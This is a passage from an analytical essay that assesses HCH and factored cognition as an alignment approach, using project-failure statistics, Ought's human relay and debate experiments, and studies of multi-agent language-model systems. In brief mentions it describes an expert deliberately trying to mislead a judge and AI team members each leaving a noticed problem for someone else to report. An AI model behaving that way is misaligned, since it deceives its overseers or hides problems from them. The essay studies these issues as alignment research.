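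Denrell also thinks people call the same behaviour "visionary management" or "reckless behavior" depending on how it turned out. If the 787 had arrived on time, business schools might now teach its outsourcing as a model of bold delegation. He concedes that counting the failures wouldn't be enough to find out what causes success, since luck and many other factors also matter.

The economist Albert Hirschman made a mistake of this kind in the 1960s. He argued that people underestimate both the difficulty of big projects and their own ability to solve the problems, so their ignorance helps by getting projects started. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, points out that Hirschman studied only 11 projects and told a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. Sawyer, whose work inspired Hirschman, had looked at 10 to 15 projects and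 left out the failures. In larger samples, planners are usually too optimistic about benefits as well as costs. A defender of HCH who expects the workers to find a way round any obstacle, because the engineers on Apollo did, reasons much as Hirschman did.

### Counting the attempts

Official business statistics include the businesses that failed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows one group of new American business establishments until March 2017. The average survivor had 9.1 employees in 1995 and 22.7 in 2017, but the group as a whole employed 1.8 million fewer people than it had at the start, a fall of 44 percent.

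Newer groups have fared about as this would suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) reports that 34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating ten years later, and Sherwood News (2025) reports that 51.6 percent of firms founded in March 2019 lasted five years. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics counted 317,000 new businesses and 280,000 closures in 2024.

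Figures on business closures are reliable but have little to do with HCH. An establishment is usually a single location, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) explains, so when a chain shuts one shop, that counts as a closure. Owners also close profitable businesses when they retire. Most new businesses are small and never have to split up a hard problem.

Large projects are a closer comparison. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has collected the results of more than 16,000 of them, from dams to Olympic Games. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* dates the earliest to 1910. His co-author, the journalist Dan Gardner, told Mind Tools (2023) that every big project promises a cost, a completion date and some benefits, and the two report how many projects keep those promises.

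Other studies have counted projects differently. *Project delivery performance* (Chapman, 2024) examined all 138 major road schemes completed in England from 2001 to 2016. PMI, a professional body for project managers, surveyed more than 5,800 people and counted a project as a success if its value exceeded the effort and expense.

| Projects | What counts as success | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
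| Flyvbjerg's database | On budget | Nearly 48% |
| Flyvbjerg's database | On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| Flyvbjerg's database | On budget and on time, with the promised benefits | 0.5% |
| English road schemes | On or under budget | 42% |
| English road schemes | Benefits worth at least the cost | 93% |
| PMI's survey | Value worth the effort and expense | 50% |

English road schemes were slightly less likely to stay within budget than the projects in Flyvbjerg's database, yet nearly all of them were worth building. Chapman and Flyvbjerg reach different results largely because they define success differently. A road that costs £50 million and brings benefits worth £100 million passes Chapman's test because its benefits exceed its cost, but it fails Flyvbjerg's if its planners promised benefits worth £120 million.

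Flyvbjerg measures cost against the budget at the time of the decision to build. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) defends this choice because decision-makers had only that figure to go on, but accepts that estimates become more accurate later. So the 0.5 per cent depends on how honest and careful the promises were, as well as on how well people did the work.

Governments and firms tend to approve the projects that look best on paper, and those are often the ones whose planners underestimated the cost most. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest". HCH could have the same problem even if no one wants to mislead. A worker who asks 20 copies for possible approaches and picks the most promising will tend to pick one whose author was too optimistic.

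Averages also hide how bad the worst cases are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 computing projects. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. A few disasters account for the gap, including a job estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is roughly (*x*/2)^−1.3, so about 41 per cent of them cost more than four times the estimate and 16 per cent more than eight times.

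Even this sample leaves out many failures. It contains no cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to share their records. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think actual results are probably worse than those in the sample.

### Failures that people remember

For years the best-known figures on software projects were, if anything, biased towards failure. The Standish Group (1995), a research company, reported that 31.1 per cent of software projects would be cancelled and that 52.7 per cent would cost 189 per cent of their original estimates. According to Communications of the ACM, most of the papers and reports that complain of a "software crisis" cite this one study.

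*How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, reports that the company asked executives to "share failure stories". The company also described its main result inconsistently, sometimes as an overrun of 189 per cent and sometimes as a cost of 189 per cent of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89 per cent. Three other surveys from about that time found average overruns of 33 or 34 per cent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how the company chose its projects, it replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free. They acknowledge that they can't prove the figure wrong without that information.

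*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) applied the Standish definitions to 1,211 real projects and found that the resulting figures didn't reflect how those projects had gone. One problem is that the definitions reward bad estimating, since a manager who doubles every estimate will rarely go over budget.

Chapman thinks researchers have given infrastructure a similarly bad reputation by repeating claims that rest on unpublished data. Half of the English road schemes overran by 2.4 per cent or less, and the savings on some schemes outweighed the overruns on others. He admits that roads in one country may not be typical. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company and Chapman is a vice president of a project managers' association.

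Office anecdotes have the same bias. If the people in an office hand over 1,000 pieces of work a month and 10 go wrong, they will tell stories only about those 10. Wentworth's car dealership and web page examples show how a handover can fail, but a critic predicting that HCH will fail needs to know how often handovers fail, just as a proponent needs to know how many projects like Apollo failed.

### One success or a forecast

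One success, such as the Apollo program, is enough to prove that people who each know a small part of a problem can sometimes solve it together, however many other projects fail. But Apollo proves this only for people with memories and colleagues, which workers in weak HCH don't have.

To predict whether a new organisation will succeed, a forecaster needs a base rate, meaning how often similar attempts succeed. Nobody has a record of large HCH trees, so the forecaster has to choose a comparison, and the rates in the table above range from 0.5 to 93 per cent. English roads are a poor comparison because the same agency had built many of them, whereas a tree working on an unanswered question is more like a first attempt at a new kind of project.

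A low base rate of success matters less for HCH than for human institutions, because HCH can easily be run many times. Suppose a tree gets the right answer one time in ten, and the user runs 50 trees independently. The chance that at least one is right is 99.5 per cent, but the user will also have about 45 wrong answers. If somebody can recognise the right answer, the user can keep it. Otherwise, an answer picked at random still has only a one in ten chance of being right. Taking the most common answer helps if the wrong trees make different mistakes, which is doubtful for copies of one person.

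### A hundred splits in a row

The same difficulty arises inside a single tree, where small chances of failure compound, as in the earlier example of 1,000 subproblems. If a tree needs 100 good splits, and each split has an independent 99 per cent chance of being good, all of them will be good only about 37 per cent of the time.

Defenders of HCH would reply that other workers can check each split and ask for a new one if it is bad. Let *p* be the chance that a split is good and *c* the chance that the checker catches a bad one. If the checker never rejects a good split, and workers keep trying until the checker accepts one, the chance that the accepted split is good is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). For example, if *p* is 99 per cent and *c* is 90 per cent, that chance is about 99.9 per cent.

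| Share of bad splits that the checker catches | Chance that all 100 accepted splits are good |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Retrying is easy, but it helps only if the checker can see what is wrong, and the checker, who also has only 15 minutes, may be unable to. Once other workers have built the parts of a program, tests can reveal that it was divided badly, but many other problems have no such test.

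Voting among several copies also has a limit, because it can't remove errors that every copy shares. Suppose 1 per cent of splits are bad, and half of those come from a shared blind spot. Voting can then cut the rate of bad splits to 0.5 per cent at best, so the chance that 100 splits are all good is at most 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, and in one way this makes it too pessimistic. If copies go wrong mainly on certain kinds of question, the mistakes will cluster, and more trees will contain none. HCH would then do well on most questions and very badly on a few, much like the computing projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think those disasters may happen because the parts of a computing system depend on one another. In their computer simulation, a fault in one component can set off a chain reaction in others. A bad split near the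 top of an HCH tree could do similar damage, because every worker below it would be working on the wrong question. A good record on ordinary questions would be weak evidence of how often this happens.

### How bad methods disappear

A company can divide up work badly without anyone inside it noticing. If its products are poor enough, customers leave and it closes. Surviving institutions work as well as they do partly because so many others have failed in public, although Denrell's argument implies that some survivors were only lucky.

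Institutions can also learn from failures they survive. England's road agency evaluated its major schemes, usually one or five years after they opened. In the second half of the period Chapman studied, the typical scheme cost 6 per cent less than budgeted. Chapman thinks the most likely reasons include better cost estimates, stricter approval and lessons from earlier schemes.

Visible failure doesn't always lead institutions to improve. Flyvbjerg reports that overruns on very large projects stayed high for the 70 years with comparable data, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of overruns on computing projects from 2002 to 2014. Politicians get attention for starting a project and may have left office by the time it has to be paid for.

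Customers would not put a bad HCH tree out of business, so people outside the tree would have to select what works. They could write many manuals for splitting questions, test each one on questions whose answers they know but the workers don't, and keep the manuals that do best. If workers using one manual answer 300 such questions without a mistake, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate on questions of that kind is below 1 per cent.

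The testers would also have to count the manuals that failed. Suppose they try 1,000 useless manuals on ten yes-or-no questions, and workers with each manual do no better than tossing a coin. On average, about one manual will produce ten right answers by luck. Anyone who sees only that manual's results will think it excellent, so the testers need to test it again on new questions.

Tests like these can use only questions whose answers somebody can check. A manual might do well on them because it teaches workers to rely on checks that aren't available for the real question. Judging answers by how convincing they are would bring back the problem of persuasive falsehoods. People can check some answers later, for example by comparing a forecast about next year with what happens. But they might have to act on an answer about how to align a powerful AI system to discover that it was wrong.

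## What happened when people and AI systems worked under HCH-like limits

To test whether people who each see very little can solve a problem together, researchers can use problems whose answers a computer can check immediately. Ought ran such tests with volunteers and contractors from 2018 to 2020, and other researchers have run similar tests with AI models since 2025. The AI tests are closer to HCH in one respect, because researchers can run many copies of one model and control exactly what each copy sees.

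### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which programmers took ten-minute turns on a problem. Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on amplification, had proposed the game. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Each later player continued from the notes and code already there. The relay ended when a player's answer passed the website's check.

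By Ought's final count, 103 volunteer programmers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Ought (2018) had earlier counted 98 players and 281 turns, with only 25 problems getting five turns or more.

Ought thought that a player would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The relays averaged 72 minutes per problem, so the same people working alone for that long would probably have solved many more than four. The comparison is rough, because some relays stopped after a turn or two, and Ought says that some players couldn't have solved these problems alone either.

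The longest relay had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made a lot of progress, but one line of code wrongly recorded the first digit of a number as unused, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. In a program that size, nobody could find it in ten minutes. On another problem, the answer was still wrong by 0.00000001 after 13 attempts. Other relays went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, the players quickly built on one another's work and had the right answer after three turns.

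One player later wrote that in some relays he received a ten-page document of everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and that a few times he spent all ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. On one problem about prime numbers, for example, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in one turn without understanding the rest. He said it wasn't always possible to find such a task.

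Another participant gave Wentworth a less favorable account. In it, people repeated each other's work, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought Ought's own account basically matched this, and it does for many of the relays, but not for Prize Strings.

Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. Shlegeris had suggested a sample problem about cube numbers, which he thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. Shah guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or more than 250 hours and 1,500 turns, and that it would never finish unless some player could solve the whole problem in ten minutes. He was more hopeful about problems that take 45 minutes, but found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer,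 and leave instructions for others to program. He added that his model was wrong because he couldn't properly imagine the strategies players might develop. Looking back, he said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. As he remembered it, Ought also deliberately tested the hardest cases, which would make a failure less informative.

Ought drew no firm conclusion. It said that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working on these problems, but that it hadn't compared the two rigorously. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the experiment, later said he couldn't tell whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the players or the software.

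That caution is reasonable, since the players were strangers of very uneven skill with no common protocol. Ought noticed that people needed several turns to learn to improve the next player's position rather than rush ahead themselves. But the players also had advantages over workers in weak HCH, because they could see the original problem and everything earlier players had written. The relay tests step 1 of the argument from imitation fairly directly, and it showed that notes were a poor replacement for memory when people were untrained and had ten-minute turns.

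### Trees of readers

Ought also ran experiments in which people worked in a tree of workspaces and each person saw only their own. In seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so they finished only a few.

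The time limit made people frantic, and Ought decided it would be better to limit how much each person could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters each way. It also introduced "oracles", people with all the background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that everyone believed a tree could handle. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments probably hadn't reached the hard part yet.

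In March 2019 Ought switched from asking people to produce answers to asking them to judge answers. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that trees that produce answers to interesting questions had become extremely large, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read the review each gave an answer. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and a different judge decided in the same way which expert's reply to each question was honest.

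The trees of judges also grew very large. One ran for more than two months without reaching a decision, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

Ought had hoped players would discover good strategies on their own, since the rules rewarded winning. They mostly found tricks that worked only for this game and for album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to focus on designing strategies, ideally people who knew some probability and logic. This supports Shah's point about the value of a common protocol, but it also means that people outside the tree do much of the hard thinking. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that its method worked reliably.

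The last of these experiments gave the clearest numbers. Ought (2020) had someone read a full Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. That person supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second person who had read the review added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim passed only if all its steps passed. Ought analysed 49 claims and 2,722 judgements.

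Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges also saw subclaims and quotations, they together accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so they were right 69 per cent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have given 51 per cent. But Ought chose the cut-off for a pass after seeing the data, and two other cut-offs it tried gave 59 and 55 per cent.

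The judges often missed context that the quotations left out. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were too spread out to fit into a 200-character quotation. Judges on different branches couldn't have put those clues together. Ought expected larger trees to help but didn't get as far as testing them.

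Ought also tried to automate the splitting by training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to break questions into Google searches. One question was which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended is the newest. The system answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Later models can split up much harder tasks.

### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position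 for the next call to use.

If one move in 1,000 goes wrong, a chain like this makes about 1,049 mistakes, and a single mistake ruins the solution. So the researchers had several calls make each move, and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. Let *p* be the chance that one call is right, and suppose all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes is then 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). When *p* is 99.9 per cent and *k* is 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion, and the whole puzzle is solved 99.9 per cent of the time. When *p* is 99 per cent, the puzzle is solved only about 34 per cent of the time with a lead of three, but about 99 per cent of the time with a lead of four.

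The system solved the puzzle without an error. The formula assumes that the calls make mistakes independently, which was not quite true. The first two calls were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by throwing away any answer that was badly formatted or unusually long, because the model tended to write such answers when its reasoning had gone wrong.

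The calculation also supports making tasks very small. If each call made 1,000 moves with 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would be fully correct, so there would be hardly any correct answers to vote for.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that this approach could lead to AI that solves problems as large as those organisations and societies handle. The result is strong evidence that workers who each see almost none of the task can reliably carry out a huge plan. But the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, and they say they were testing models' ability to carry out instructions separately from their ability to think of a solution. The puzzle also suits short-lived workers unusually well, because the position of 20 disks fits in a few lines and contains everything the next worker needs. Ought's 41 programmers had to pass on their partial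 understanding of a program, which would not have fit in a few lines.

### A model that calls itself on pieces of a text

In an experiment closer to Ought's idea of pointers, a model had to decide how to split the work. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long text outside the model and told the model only the text's length, its opening and how to access the rest. The model then wrote code that cut the text into pieces and called another model on each one. Each call saw only what the code passed to it. In deeper versions, the models that received the pieces could make calls of their own.

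The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, which was one of the best models at the time. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, handled the calls on individual pieces.

| Task | Reads the text directly | Text stored outside, no calls | One level of calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Questions needing several of 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
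| Labelling entries and combining the labels | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model, since many of those texts were too long for it to read. Model calls on pieces of the text mattered more in the last two tasks, where the answer depends on almost every line. The most impressive result was on the comparison of pairs, where the text was only about 32,000 tokens long (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). GPT-5 could read all of it but still got almost nothing right. With three levels of calls, it scored 76 and cost a little over twice as much.

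This is good evidence for isolated workers, because a tree of them beat a single model that could see everything at once. It also fits the earlier estimate that a tree can compare every pair of passages in a year's notes. But a short program can list every pair of entries, and no such program is available for finding the clues that show whether a reviewer means teenagers or immature adults. The model at the top also kept working through many rounds and stored its intermediate results externally, so it had much more continuity than an HCH worker with one session.

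*Recursive Language Models* mostly used existing models with new instructions, while *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to work recursively. Such a model opens a fresh context for a subproblem, where it can't see the larger task. It may open more contexts inside that one, and it passes back only the answer. This is probably the closest anyone has come to training a weak HCH directly. According to the paper's title, the models also work outside the domain they trained on, which is encouraging.

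### The same budget divided in different ways

Most comparisons of agent teams give the team more computation than the single agent, so they can't show whether dividing the work helped. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues gave both the same instructions, tools and total budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as a single agent and in four kinds of team with up to four agents, for a total of 260 combinations.

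In one kind of team, the agents worked in isolation and the system joined their answers together. In another, one agent gave out subtasks and read the results, and could repeat this several times, much like an HCH worker with one level below it. The other two kinds let the agents talk to each other. The table compares the performance of the first two kinds with that of a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Isolated agents | One agent directing others |
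|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all the tasks and all four kinds of team, but the results varied enormously. A financial question splits easily, because one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news. To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the right places and crafts the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the supplies, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Even teams whose agents could talk to each other did 39 to 42 per cent worse than single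 agents at this.

Kim and colleagues also report that isolated agents multiplied errors by 17, while teams with a director multiplied them by four. These figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the extra-work figures had no significant link with performance once the researchers controlled for other differences between the teams.

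The fixed budget makes this a test of efficiency. A defender of HCH, who expects to use thousands of times more labour, can accept that a team with the same budget often does worse. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and ran only 20 examples per combination for two of the task sets. It does show that how well splitting works depends heavily on the task, which fits Simon's argument about weakly connected parts.

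### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project much larger than any of these tasks. In early 2026, sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks on a C compiler, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. They wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler can build Linux for three types of processor.

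Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, as in HCH. But the agents shared all the code and kept files that recorded progress and failed approaches. An agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. Nobody directed the agents, and they didn't send each other messages. Colfer and Baldwin describe open-source developers coordinating through the program itself in much the same way.

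If the agents ran without a break, the average session lasted 2.7 hours, far longer than 15 minutes. It produced about 70,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words of reasoning and code.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Building Linux was one giant task, though, and every agent found the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini, who could see the whole problem, found a new way to split it. He had GCC, an established compiler, build most of Linux and the new compiler build a random selection of files. A failure then pointed to those files, and each agent had a different bug to fix.

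The compiler has weaknesses that Brooks might have predicted. Agents often duplicated existing code, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. The compiler produced slow code and relied on GCC for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Earlier versions of Opus did much less on the same project, so better models may remove some of these weaknesses without any change in how the agents work together.

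Copies that think alike can also all choose the same option even without a bug. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to either A, which could complete six jobs, or B, which could complete two. The agents had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. They learned that A had just started working again, and in all 24 runs with Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, all nine chose A, so only six jobs were completed and B was idle. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of 74 per cent, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. HCH can avoid this where the worker above gives each copy a different job, but workers on separate branches who choose their own approach could all pick the same one.

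Larger teams of programming agents also take more work to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built applications, and the number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. These token counts don't show that the larger teams built worse applications.

### What each group of workers had to go on

| Experiment | Shared files | Memory between turns | Knew the overall goal | Automatic checks |
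|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's relay | Notes and code | Only players who came back | Yes | Final answer only |
| Ought's trees for SAT questions | No | Little, though players discussed strategy | Usually not | No |
| Ought's judges of album reviews | No | No | Own question only | Quotations had to be genuine |
| Ought's judges of film reviews | No | No | Own step only | No |
| The million-move puzzle | No, only the current position | No | Yes | Format and length, then voting |
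| Recursive language models | The stored text and results | Only the model that makes the calls | Only the model at the top | No |
| Teams with equal budgets | Mostly messages, or nothing | Within one task | Yes | On some tasks |
| The compiler | Code, notes and claimed tasks | Only through the files | Yes | Yes, throughout |

The best evidence for isolated trees comes from the million-move puzzle, recursive language models and, less strongly, the gains in financial analysis. In each, a worker could do a piece properly without knowing what the other workers had found. The recursive models chose their own way to split the text, so they are the better guide to HCH, but their trees were only three levels deep. None of these workers had to invent a concept that later workers would need, so the experiments don't test Yudkowsky's objection.

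The compiler shows what short-lived workers can do with shared files, constant tests and a clear goal. It makes strong HCH more plausible for work that a computer can check, but it is hardly evidence for weak HCH, whose workers can't search shared files for code that another branch has written.

Ought's relay gave its players shared files and a clear goal, but most groups still failed. Carlini's compiler project may have gone better because of its tests, because its sessions were much longer, or because its workers were copies of one capable programmer while Ought's were strangers. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

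### Teams whose members each behave well

These experiments all measure how much a group can do. Two studies from late 2026 are also relevant to how well group members look after the interests of one another or of anyone else.

*Worse Together* (2026) describes 77 situations in which several users want the same limited resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when a single agent served everyone. Because the separate agents acted for different people, the result fits Dai's view that conflicting interests cause much of the trouble in organisations, a problem HCH's copies wouldn't have.

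*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies cooperative teams of agents that have each been through alignment training. It builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that alignment in individual agents may not always carry over to a group. The paper focuses on diffusion of responsibility, where people in a crowd each leave it to somebody else to act. Psychologists have studied this in bystanders, and sociologists in organisational safety failures such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The paper concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent the problem. Naumov and Tao reached a similar conclusion in 2025, though they meant something different by the term.

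In HCH, the top worker has authority over the final answer but reads only the answers to their own subquestions. A worker lower down could still notice a problem and leave it for someone else to report.
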